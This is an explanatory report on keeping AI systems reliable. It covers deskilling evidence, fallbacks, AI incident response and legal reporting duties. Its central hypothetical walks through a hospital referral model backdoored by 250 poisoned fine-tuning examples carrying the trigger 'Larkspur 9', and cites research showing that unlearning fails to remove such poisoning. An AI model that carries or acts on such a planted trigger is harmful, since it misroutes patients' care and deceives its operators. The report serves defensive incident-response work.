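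Four Polish centres introduced the AI system in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in about the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower after the introduction.

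That result is worrying, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the doctors may have been more rushed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, perhaps partly because unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

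Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, compared with 28.4 per cent before the centres had any AI. This raises another doubt about whether lost skill alone explains the decline, because one would expect the AI to make up for at least some of that loss, and perhaps all. A change in patients would have lowered the rate both with and without AI. However, the difference between 25.3 and 28.4 per cent could be due to chance, so these results don't settle the matter.

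Other evidence is thin and inconsistent. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites a prospective trial in which doctors' skills neither improved nor declined. In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as hypothesis-generating rather than definitive. They also note that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills.

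Doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience are unlikely to have lost much skill in three months. They may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which is the explanation the researchers lean towards. Attention might recover quickly once staff know the AI will be unavailable for a while, but control room staff who haven't run a plant manually for three years may have forgotten the procedure itself.

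### Practice, staffing and neglected fallbacks

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who use AI may shift their attention to other parts of the examination, which isn't harmful if they can still work without it. They propose regular work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. This is sensible advice, but there is little direct evidence yet of how much practice is enough.

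Practice days without AI may reduce detection only slightly. If AI raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points, about the average gain in earlier trials, turning it off on one day in 20 lowers the overall rate by 0.4 points. But practice days produce few results to audit. A hospital needs about 820 examinations in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. A doctor who performs 1,000 a year would do only 50 on practice days. The hospital would have to pool results from many doctors or use simulated cases with a known number of growths.

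A fallback also needs enough skilled staff. Suppose a bank's fraud detector fails, and the bank falls back on fixed rules that set aside 1 per cent of a million daily payments for review. At five minutes each, those 10,000 payments take 833 hours to check, or one eight-hour day for 104 people. If the bank has 20 reviewers, they can check only 1,920 payments a day. The bank therefore has to decide beforehand which payments they check first, and whether to block or allow the rest. It may also need the same 20 people to find out why the detector failed.

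Like an unused backup supplier, an unused fallback can stop working without anyone noticing. A telephone number changes, or the last engineer who knew the manual procedure retires. If a fallback has a 2 per cent chance of breaking each month and nobody tests it, the chance that it no longer works after three years is

1 − 0.98^36 ≈ 52%

If staff test the fallback once a year and repair any faults, it will be out of order about 11 per cent of the time on average. With monthly tests, the figure is about 1 per cent.

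A fallback that still works as designed can also become inadequate as the system it supports grows. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they worked during smaller power cuts, but by December 2025 it had far more cars on the road. A utility that wrote its manual procedure for 20 power stations may now have to coordinate thousands of batteries and solar installations. It can test whether the procedure still works by running one district manually for an hour on a day with low demand, with the normal system ready to take over.

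## Responding to an incident and restoring the system

While a fallback keeps the service running, the operator has to find out what went wrong, repair the AI system and help anyone it harmed. The following hypothetical case illustrates these steps.

A hospital receives 500 referral forms a day, each with a box where patients can describe their problem. A language model marks each form as urgent or routine and books an appointment. The hospital made the model by fine-tuning an open one on 10,000 past forms. About 50 forms a day are urgent, and the clinics have 60 urgent appointments a day. Ten days after a new version goes into service, a cardiologist notices that several patients with mild complaints were given urgent appointments. Their forms all contain the words "Larkspur 9".

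### Working out what kind of incident it is

Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of AI incident in *AI Incident Management*, a presentation at NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents. In the first, someone attacks the AI system, for instance by poisoning its data or stealing the model. In the second, AI causes harm through misuse or malfunction. The hospital can't yet tell which category its incident belongs to, and it has four explanations to check.

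| Explanation | What the hospital would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Attack | Strange text in the forms, or changes to data or settings that nobody authorised |
| Drift | The old and new versions make the same mistakes on recent forms |
| Faulty update | The old version gets the forms right, and there is no sign of tampering |
| Misuse | The model works as designed, but staff use it for patients or purposes it was never meant for |

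Staff run 12 of the suspicious forms through the old version, which marks 11 as routine, so drift is unlikely. When they delete "Larkspur 9" from the forms, the new version also marks them as routine. They find the same words in 250 of the fine-tuning examples, all labelled urgent. A contractor's account uploaded these examples at 2 a.m., when the contractor's office was closed. Someone has planted a hidden trigger and is presumably selling it to patients who want faster appointments.

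The incident looked like a malfunction at first, and the attack arrived through an update, so it doesn't fit into one row. It makes sense to treat an unexplained incident as a possible attack until there is evidence against it. If the cause turns out to be drift, the hospital has wasted a few hours, but it can't recover logs that it deleted before ruling out an attack.

### Limiting the damage

The hospital stops the model from booking appointments, and nurses sort the forms by hand. The hospital also disables the contractor's login and changes the model's password for the appointment system, in case the intruder has that too.

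NIST summarised the workshop in Internal Report 8621, which its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced in November. According to ExecutiveGov, participants said isolating one computer may not contain a compromised AI agent, because the agent can reach other tools and services. They wanted responders to remove the agent's permissions, for example by revoking its credentials.

Revoking a credential can also break other services that use it. If the hospital's appointment reminders rely on the same password, patients stop receiving them. Saul (2026), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, warns that improvised containment can do more damage than the attacker. Stopping an agent halfway through a task may leave records inconsistent, and isolating a collection of documents may disable every service that searches it. He recommends deciding beforehand what the options are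 for each component, how each would harm the service, and who has the authority to accept that harm. Saul leads the AWS team that helps customers with security incidents, so he has probably seen many, but he gives no figures.

### Preserving evidence

Before repairing anything, the hospital copies the weights, system prompt, settings, software and fine-tuning examples, along with the forms and the model's answers. It stores the copy where the people who run the model can't change it.

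The hospital needs all of this because a language model may not repeat its mistake. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants saw this as an obstacle to investigations. Suppose the faulty version wrongly marks a form as urgent 70 per cent of the time. An investigator who reruns the form once has a 30 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Running it 20 times on each version gives a much better estimate of how often each makes the mistake, but this is possible only if the hospital still has the exact versions and settings. With a hosted model, the supplier may already have replaced them.

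Some of the evidence needed to investigate an incident must be collected beforehand. In NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that investigations fail if nobody has captured what is needed to reproduce the event. Saul finds that customers often lack logs of prompts and answers, a history of model versions, and records of access to training data.

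According to MeriTalk, participants also saw a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The hospital can reduce this conflict by storing the forms from the affected days separately, letting only the investigators open them, and setting a date to delete them.

### How delay adds to the work

The cardiologist noticed the problem after 10 days. The hospital then took another day to decide to stop the model, because the managers concerned had to meet first. The number of forms it has to review is

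forms per day × (days to detect + days to decide) = 500 × (10 + 1) = 5,500

Going back to the old version takes an hour. If the faulty version kept working during that time, an instant rollback would save only about 20 forms. Halving the time to detection would save 2,500 forms. Letting the manager on duty stop the model within an hour, without a meeting, would save about 480.

This hospital should buy better monitoring before it buys a faster way to restore models. Priorities differ for a system that acts thousands of times a minute, such as Knight Capital's trading software. MeriTalk reports that participants worried about automated attacks that unfold faster than people can react. An operator facing that risk needs a rule that stops the system automatically.

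The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows when the fault began. If an earlier version had the same trigger, the review has to go back further.

### Finding and helping the people affected

Reviewing all 5,500 forms at 10 minutes each would take 917 hours. The hospital can shorten this by running the forms through the old version and starting with those on which the two versions disagree. Suppose there are 400, of which 220 contain "Larkspur 9" and the rest reflect ordinary differences between versions. Reading all 400 would take 67 hours. Staff begin with any forms that the new version marked as routine and the old one marks as urgent, because those patients may be seriously ill and still waiting.

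Both versions may share a fault, so staff also read 300 randomly chosen forms from the remaining 5,100. If they find more errors than usual, they have to widen the review.

The attack also delayed care for patients whose forms the model had marked correctly. The clinics received 70 patients a day, including 20 false urgent cases, but had only 60 appointments. After 11 days, 110 patients were waiting, and a new urgent patient had to wait nearly two days longer than before. A search for wrong decisions won't find these people, so the hospital also has to review the cases of everyone who was in the queue. It can add clinics to clear the backlog, and doctors should check whether the delay made anyone worse and tell those patients what happened.

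The hospital shouldn't simply cancel the 220 suspicious appointments, since some of those patients may need urgent care. A nurse can reassess them. The hospital should also correct the labels on the patients' forms before it retrains the model, and it may have a legal duty to report the incident.

### Choosing a repair

The following times are rough guesses for this example.

| Repair | Time | When it can work | When it fails |
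|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the input | Minutes | Staff know what the harmful input looks like | The attacker changes the wording |
| Roll back | An hour | A sound earlier version still suits the service | The earlier version has the same fault or no longer fits the data |
| Retrain from a clean checkpoint | Days | Staff can identify the bad records and have a sound starting point | Bad records remain, or the starting point is itself poisoned |
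| Remove the influence of bad data | Hours or days | A method exists that works on this kind of model | The trigger survives |
| Replace the model | Months | Another product can do the job | The new product uses the same faulty base model |

A filter that sends every form containing "Larkspur 9" to a nurse is a good first step. But "Larkspur-9" or "larkspur nine" might also work as triggers, and the intruder may have planted a second phrase that nobody has found.

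Rollback gets rid of the trigger if the old version is clean. However, the old version may have become outdated since the hospital last used it. Suppose the hospital began accepting children in the meantime, and they now make up 10 per cent of the forms. The old version is wrong about 20 per cent of the children and 4 per cent of the adults, so its overall error rate is

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 4% = 5.6%

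The faulty version is wrong on about 3 per cent of ordinary forms, for adults and children alike, and on the 20 trigger forms a day. Its overall error rate is about 7 per cent. Rolling back reduces total errors but makes the model far less accurate on children's forms. The hospital could use the old version for adults and have nurses sort the 50 children's forms a day.

Saul points out that rollback can also break software that depends on the newer version. If the new version sorts forms into urgent, soon and routine, but the old one uses only urgent and routine, a waiting list for "soon" patients will stay empty without any error message. A hospital that restores an old copy of the whole server may also bring back security flaws it had already patched.

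Besides the weights, the hospital therefore has to back up the system prompt, settings, thresholds, safeguards, software and any documents the system searches, so that it can reproduce a version. If it restores last month's weights with this month's prompt, it gets a combination that nobody has tested. To retrain the model, it also needs the training data and a record of where each item came from. Backups also have to go back far enough. If the hospital keeps daily copies of its data for 14 days, and the intruder added the false examples 30 days before anyone noticed, every copy contains them.

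### Retraining without the bad data

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at some stage of its training. The hospital can use the open model it downloaded before fine-tuning as its checkpoint, remove the 250 false examples from the training data, and repeat the fine-tuning in a few days. If 2,000 of the 10,000 examples came from the contractor's account, it has to decide whether to discard all of them. Keeping the other 1,750 preserves useful data but risks leaving in a second trigger. Nurses could label those 1,750 again, which would take about 58 hours at two minutes each.

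If the downloaded model was already poisoned, repeating the fine-tuning may not help, and the hospital probably can't retrain the model from scratch. It has to wait for the maker to fix the model or choose another one. Continuing to train the faulty version on clean examples is quicker but less reliable, since Souly and colleagues found that training on clean text weakened a trigger only slowly.

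### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of certain records without repeating the whole training. If D is all the training data and B the bad records, the aim is

unlearn(train(D), B) ≈ train(D without B)

so the yardstick is a model that never saw the bad records.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method in 2021 that achieves this exactly. The operator splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. To remove a record, the operator retrains only the model whose part contained it. With 20 parts, removing one bad record requires retraining on a twentieth of the data. But if 250 bad records are spread at random, the chance that a given part has none is 0.95^250, or about three in a million, so the operator will almost certainly have to retrain every model. Grouping the data by source works better. The contractor's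 2,000 examples would then fill four of the 20 parts, and the other 16 models could stay as they are. The operator has to set this up before training, and the method is awkward for language models.

Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead, for example by training it to do badly on the records it should forget. The evidence for using them after an attack is poor. In 2025, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several on poisoned image classifiers and language models, and found that they failed to remove the effects of the poisoning even with a fairly large amount of computation. In 2024, Goel and colleagues found that most methods, including retraining from scratch, work only if the operator has identified most of the bad records, so this limitation also applies to the hospital.

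Knowledge removed from a model can also return when the model is compressed. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues studied methods that try to remove knowledge from a language model while preserving its other abilities. On average, the models kept 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge, but this rose to 83 per cent after compression to 4-bit numbers, a common way to run a model on cheaper computers. The experiment did not test hidden triggers, but a hospital that compresses its models should test the compressed version.

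Newer methods may do better than these. For now, unlearning seems most useful when retraining is impossible and the operator can add other safeguards. This hospital can retrain in days, so it has little reason to rely on unlearning.

### When to return to service

The hospital filters the forms at once, uses the old version for adults, and retrains over the following week. The retrained model is a new version, so it needs the same tests and gradual release as any other update. Because it follows an attack, the hospital might also set these conditions:

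- Staff know how the false examples got in and have closed that route.
- The model ignores "Larkspur 9" and 300 variations on it.
- In five days of parallel running, the model is no worse than before the incident, for adults and for children.
- Monitoring raises an alarm when a tester submits forms with a new trigger-like phrase.
- Nurses can take over again, and someone who did not make the repair has approved the return.

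Five days of parallel running would include about 250 children's forms. An error rate of 3 per cent would produce about eight errors, and a rate of 20 per cent would produce about 50. The hospital would therefore easily notice a failure as large as the old version's, but it could not reliably distinguish an error rate of 3 per cent from one of 4 per cent.

If nobody finds the cause, the hospital could let the model suggest a category while a nurse makes each decision, though after some months the nurses may start accepting every suggestion. If the model can't meet the conditions even with that restriction, the hospital should replace it.

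### When suppliers hold the evidence

This hospital could investigate quickly because it ran the model itself. If a vendor had hosted the model, the hospital might not have been able to inspect the training data or restore the old version. According to ExecutiveGov, workshop participants worried that model makers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors might each control some of the technical records or the means of repair. A hospital that buys through a reseller may have no contract with the model's maker.

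Participants recommended contract terms on incident notification, audit rights, preserving evidence and whom to contact. For a hosted referral model, a hospital might ask the supplier to

- report a suspected compromise within 24 hours
- keep version histories and logs for a year, and hand over the relevant ones within two days
- keep the previous version available for 90 days after an update
- provide a contact who can disable the model at night
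- help to identify affected decisions and pay part of the cost of reviewing them.

Such terms are only useful if the supplier can meet them. A reseller can't promise logs that the model's maker doesn't keep, so the hospital should ask to see sample logs before signing. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get these terms and might need to negotiate jointly with others.

### What NIST plans to change

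NIST's main guidance on security incidents is Special Publication 800-61, last revised in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). NIST plans to update it for AI. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A on attacks against AI systems and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. NIST has not set any deadlines. It is also considering changes to its guidance on logging and on sharing information about threats.

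Internal Report 8621, as quoted by MeriTalk, warns that traditional incident response "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply it to AI. But Saul argued at the workshop that responding to AI incidents is not a new discipline, and that the usual planning cycle still works if operators extend it to models, training data and new kinds of failure. He seems mostly right in the hospital's case, because the steps followed a conventional order. The unfamiliar parts were reproducing an output that varied and repairing a model that had no faulty line of code to correct.

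The workshop's conclusions are participants' opinions, and nobody has tested whether following them shortens incidents. Several speakers also worked for companies that sell security or incident response. But the complaints about missing records and divided responsibility are plausible, and operators can check for both problems themselves without waiting for NIST.

### Practising the recovery

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident. The hospital could begin with the cardiologist's report and reveal the contractor's login an hour later. Saul advises including the engineers who build the models and the people responsible for the service. He notes that the engineers and data scientists who know a model's history may never have taken part in an incident response. The hospital also needs doctors and nurses in the exercise, because an engineer can't judge which delayed patients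 to call first.

Staff can easily discover through a discussion that nobody knows who may stop the model. To discover that the backup lacks the system prompt, they have to restore the old version on a spare computer and run it on 1,000 past forms. If its answers differ from those in the log on more forms than its normal randomness would explain, something is missing. Staff should also try to retrieve the full record of one decision from three months ago and revoke a test credential to see what stops working.

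The hospital can time each stage of the exercise and work out how many more forms it would have to review because of the delay. If finding the right log takes six hours, that adds 125 forms. Saul says the teams that respond fastest had prepared better but didn't have more tools or people. This is his impression from AWS customers, and well-prepared teams may also be better in other ways. Still, restoring a model once or twice a year takes little effort, and it is the only way to be sure the backup works.

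## Legal duties to monitor and report, and what the reports show

Once the hospital with the poisoned referral model has restored its service, it may have to report what happened. The duty to report, and who receives the report, depend on the country and on how the law classifies the software. Most rules require reports of harm or intrusion, but few require anyone to keep measuring whether a model is still accurate.

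| Sector and rule | Who has the duty | What they monitor or report | How soon, and to whom | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in the EU (AI Act) | Suppliers, with information from operators | Performance throughout use; serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days, to a national authority | Yes, but most duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US medical devices (FDA reporting rule) | Manufacturers and hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries; for manufacturers, also dangerous malfunctions | Manufacturers: usually 30 days, to the FDA. Hospitals: 10 working days, to the FDA or the manufacturer | Yes |
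| US automated vehicles (crash-reporting order) | Manufacturers and operators named by NHTSA | Crashes | 5 days for the more serious ones, monthly for others, to NHTSA | Yes |
| US banks (model-risk guidance) | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Whether models still perform as expected | No reporting deadline | No |
| US banks (incident notification rule) | Banks | Computer incidents that seriously disrupt the bank | 36 hours, to the bank's main federal regulator | Yes |
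| US power grid (reliability standards) | Registered grid companies | Cyber incidents and attempts | 1 hour for incidents, the end of the next day for attempts, to CISA and the industry's information-sharing centre | Yes |
| US critical infrastructure (CIRCIA) | Companies that the final rule will define | Substantial cyber incidents; ransom payments | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for payments, to CISA | Not until a final rule takes effect; it was still pending on 4 September 2026 |

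### What the EU counts as high-risk

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. For critical infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A 2026 amendment, published in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrows the term "safety component" to exclude systems used only to optimise performance or save effort, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

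The Act treats this report's recurring examples quite differently.

| AI system | High-risk under the Act? | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Model that keeps a gas pipe within safe pressure | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Load forecast used to buy electricity cheaply | Probably not, unless its failure would endanger people | None |
| Model that decides whether a person gets a loan | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
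| Card fraud detector | No, because the Act exempts the detection of financial fraud | None |
| Sepsis alert sold as a medical device that needs outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Driverless taxi | Yes, but vehicle law sets the detailed duties | None under the Act |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Suppliers must address data poisoning, inputs designed to fool the model, and feedback loops in systems that keep learning. Under Article 72, the supplier must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use. Under Article 26, the operator must monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous.

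Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to report serious incidents, which include death, serious harm to health and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure (DLA Piper, 2025). The system can cause the harm directly or indirectly, so a doctor's decision based on a wrong score may count. Suppliers have two days to report disrupted infrastructure, ten to report a death and fifteen to report most other incidents, according to *Serious incident reporting*, an unofficial guide by Standard Intelligence. Jones Walker (2025) also gives a range of two to fifteen days.

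The word "irreversible" could exclude many incidents that an operator would want to know about. If a faulty model causes a four-hour blackout, its supplier could argue that the disruption was reversible because the power came back. DLA Piper reports broad industry criticism of vague terms in the definition. The European Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 but had not published the final version when Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) was written in summer 2026. By then, only a few member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for the Act.

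### Postponed duties and older systems

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards, slow preparation by national authorities, and a heavier than expected burden on companies.

The amendment leaves some doubt about when incident reporting starts. It postpones the part of the Act that contains Articles 15 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in another part, and the amendment changes some of their details without giving them a new start date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that suppliers of some AI products, including medical devices, have had to monitor and report since 2 August 2026. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives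 the postponed dates for reporting too.

The central bank's interpretation seems more workable, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are also postponed, and a supplier can hardly report incidents involving high-risk systems before those rules apply. But this isn't explicit in the text, and a cautious supplier would ask its national authority.

Under a second provision, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use on the start date only if their design later changes significantly. A private utility that installs a pressure-control model in November 2027 could therefore run it for ten years without these duties, which gives the utility a reason to avoid improving the model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

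### Medical devices: recalls and adverse events

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer must tell the FDA when its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The manufacturer usually has 30 days to report, or five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries normally to the manufacturer alone.

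These rules depend on someone noticing harm. They don't generally require a manufacturer to measure its model's accuracy in hospitals every month, although a predetermined change control plan may set tests for updates. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a closer look, but the request created no new duty.

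In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA with the agency's recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (about 6 per cent). The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

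The early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed faults that appeared quickly in use. But many of the devices were new, and any recall of a device authorised six months before the count had to be an early one. The 43 per cent figure is therefore higher than it would be if the researchers had followed every device for ten years.

Publicly traded companies made about 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recalls. Their devices may have been worse, or the companies may have sold more units to more hospitals, making faults more likely to be found. A recall can also mean that the manufacturer is looking for faults. The 890 devices with no recall include some that work well and perhaps some that nobody has checked.

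*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 adverse-event reports in the FDA's public database to 823 AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all the reports, including a laboratory system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor.

The reports don't show that the other devices were safe. A nurse can see that a glucose monitor's reading is impossible, but when software misses a faint tumour on a scan, the patient may not find out for years, and even then nobody may connect the diagnosis with the software. Some reports about the glucose monitor may also be unrelated to its AI. Babic and colleagues found missing information in the reports and argue that the database is badly suited to faults such as drift, because its categories come from conventional devices.

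### Crashes of automated vehicles

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, requires the companies it lists to report certain crashes of automated vehicles and of cars with Level 2 assistance, which can steer and brake while a driver supervises. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* explains that a crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A company therefore cannot leave out a crash on the grounds that the software switched itself off just before impact.

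Companies must report certain crashes within five days, including those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian or cyclist. They report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly. The order had been due to expire in April 2026, according to Mondaq, and NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule. In a 2026 notice, NHTSA called the reports a primary source of information about possible defects.

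The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive. Suppose company A reports 50 crashes and company B reports 20. If A drove 10 million miles and B drove one million, A had five crashes per million miles and B had 20, so B's crash rate was four times A's even though B reported fewer crashes. Even these rates might mislead if A drove mostly on quiet suburban roads.

Waymo publishes its mileage, so its crash rates can be compared with those of human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent), and fewer injury crashes overall.

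This is good evidence that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in those places. The company had a strong interest in the result, but outsiders can check the crashes against the reports to NHTSA. The human figures are less certain because drivers don't report every crash to the police. The results are also getting old, since at the two million miles a week Waymo was driving in October 2025, it would drive another 56.7 million miles in about seven months.

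The study covers too few miles to support strong conclusions about deaths. US drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so about 0.7 would be expected in the study's 56.7 million. A fleet with the same rate would have about a 50 per cent chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance (e^−0.7 ≈ 0.5).

Crash reports also miss faults that haven't yet caused a crash. Waymo knew of no collisions from the software fault that made its cars pass stopped school buses, so that fault would not have appeared in the crash data. A taxi that blocks an ambulance without touching it would not appear either. US law separately requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA of a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. That duty covers the school-bus fault only once somebody has recognised it as a defect.

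### What bank guidance asks for

For 15 years, US banks managed the risks of their models under the guidance SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many or complex models.

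The guidance advises banks to check whether each model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or markets change, which is in effect a check for drift. It also advises them to monitor models they buy, even if the vendor won't show them the code or training data, and to consider whether several models could fail together because they rely on the same data or assumptions. The guidance's definition of a model covers a card fraud detector that calculates scores statistically, but generally not the fixed payment rules a bank might use as a fallback, so the bank has to decide for itself how to test those rules.

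The guidance is not enforceable. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act if poor model management breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe practice.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece, complains that this leaves bankers to sort out the hardest questions. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to these systems. The regulators planned to ask for public comment on generative AI and AI agents, and CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned on 9 July.

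The bank incident rule in the first table is binding, and it can apply even when nobody attacked the system. If a fraud detector crashes and card payments stop across the country, the bank probably has to notify its regulator within 36 hours. But if the detector gradually misses more fraud, there may never be an incident to report, even if this costs customers more than the crash would. DORA, which requires EU banks to report major IT incidents, leaves a similar gap.

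### Energy companies and cyber incidents

The reliability standards for the North American power grid are binding, and companies that break them can be fined. They cover cyber incidents but not the accuracy of AI models. A grid company must report a successful attack within an hour of determining that it is reportable. A newer standard will require monitoring inside important control networks, with the first deadline in October 2028. Such monitoring might detect an intruder who changes a model's inputs, but not a load forecast that has become less accurate.

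US electricity companies must also report certain serious disturbances to the Department of Energy, whatever the cause. One example is an uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts of demand for at least 15 minutes. If a bad forecast led to such a loss, the department would learn of the blackout but might not learn about the forecast unless investigators looked for it. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners is more specific about monitoring AI inside a plant, but it is voluntary.

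Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 to give CISA a view of cyber incidents across sectors. The law called for a final rule by autumn 2025 (*CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). In July 2026, CISA expected to finish the rule that September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). The rule was still pending on 4 September (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026).

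The proposed rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026). It would be useful for reporting attacks on AI systems, such as false sensor readings sent by an intruder. Ordinary drift and faulty updates would normally fall outside it because they are not cyber incidents.

### Why more reports can mean less harm

Reports of AI errors can rise even as harm falls, because an error is reported only if someone notices it, recognises the AI's part in it and decides to report it. Suppose an AI alert used in hospitals contributes to 1,000 serious errors a year nationwide. If staff recognise 10 per cent of them as AI errors and report a fifth of those, there are 20 reports. The next year, a better version cuts the errors to 750, and better monitoring helps staff recognise 20 per cent. If they still report a fifth of the errors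 they recognise, the number of reports rises to 30.

A bad update can go unnoticed if reports don't include the software version. Suppose a supplier receives 30 reports, half of them about a new version that has handled only a tenth of the patients. The new version's report rate per patient is nine times that of the old one, but an investigator who knows only the product's name has no reason to suspect the update. The FDA's standard form has fields for a device's model, serial and lot numbers, but no dedicated field for drift or for the version of a learned model. A careful reporter can describe both in the free text, but they are harder to count there.

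Companies may send several versions of a report about the same crash, so counting every row in the file would overstate the number of crashes. NHTSA also found that some companies had confused automated driving with Level 2 assistance, so sorting crashes by the stated system would put some in the wrong group.

Public databases of AI incidents have a different weakness, because they rely heavily on news stories. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in one such database for 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before. The increase may reflect more harm from AI, but journalists were also writing more about AI, and more people were using it. News coverage favours failures that are easy to film and make good stories, such as a stalled driverless taxi, so the databases would probably miss a pump model that wasted electricity for six months.

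These databases are still useful for finding kinds of failure an operator hasn't considered. To estimate how often a failure happens, the operator needs to know how many times the system was used and how hard anyone looked for errors.

### Binding duties or voluntary guidance

The main argument for binding duties to report is that the organisation that bears the burden of a report often isn't the one that benefits from it. A hospital that reports a faulty sepsis alert uses staff time and may attract a lawsuit, while other hospitals get the warning. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and accountability among the aims of Article 73. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting essential to NHTSA's work.

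Vehicle data partly supports this argument. Outsiders can check Waymo's crash record because the law requires the company to report crashes, but they can't check its ratio of remote workers to cars, which it declined to disclose. A company with a poor record would have even less reason to volunteer such information.

Opponents of broad duties say they are costly and could overwhelm regulators with unimportant reports. When NHTSA eased its crash reporting rules in 2025, its chief counsel said that companies would develop vehicles faster and spend less time on unnecessary process, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Mondaq reports that critics of the proposed CIRCIA rule feared too many low-impact reports and poor coordination with existing rules. A grid company hit by one attack might have to tell CISA, the industry's information-sharing centre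 and the Department of Energy while its staff are trying to restore power.

Duplicate reporting justifies combining the forms, but it is a weak argument against having a duty to report. CIRCIA already allows a company to skip a second report if another agency receives substantially the same information in time and has an agreement to share it with CISA. The AI Act has a similar exception. Medical devices have their own EU reporting system, so Article 73 requires reports about them only for infringements of fundamental rights.

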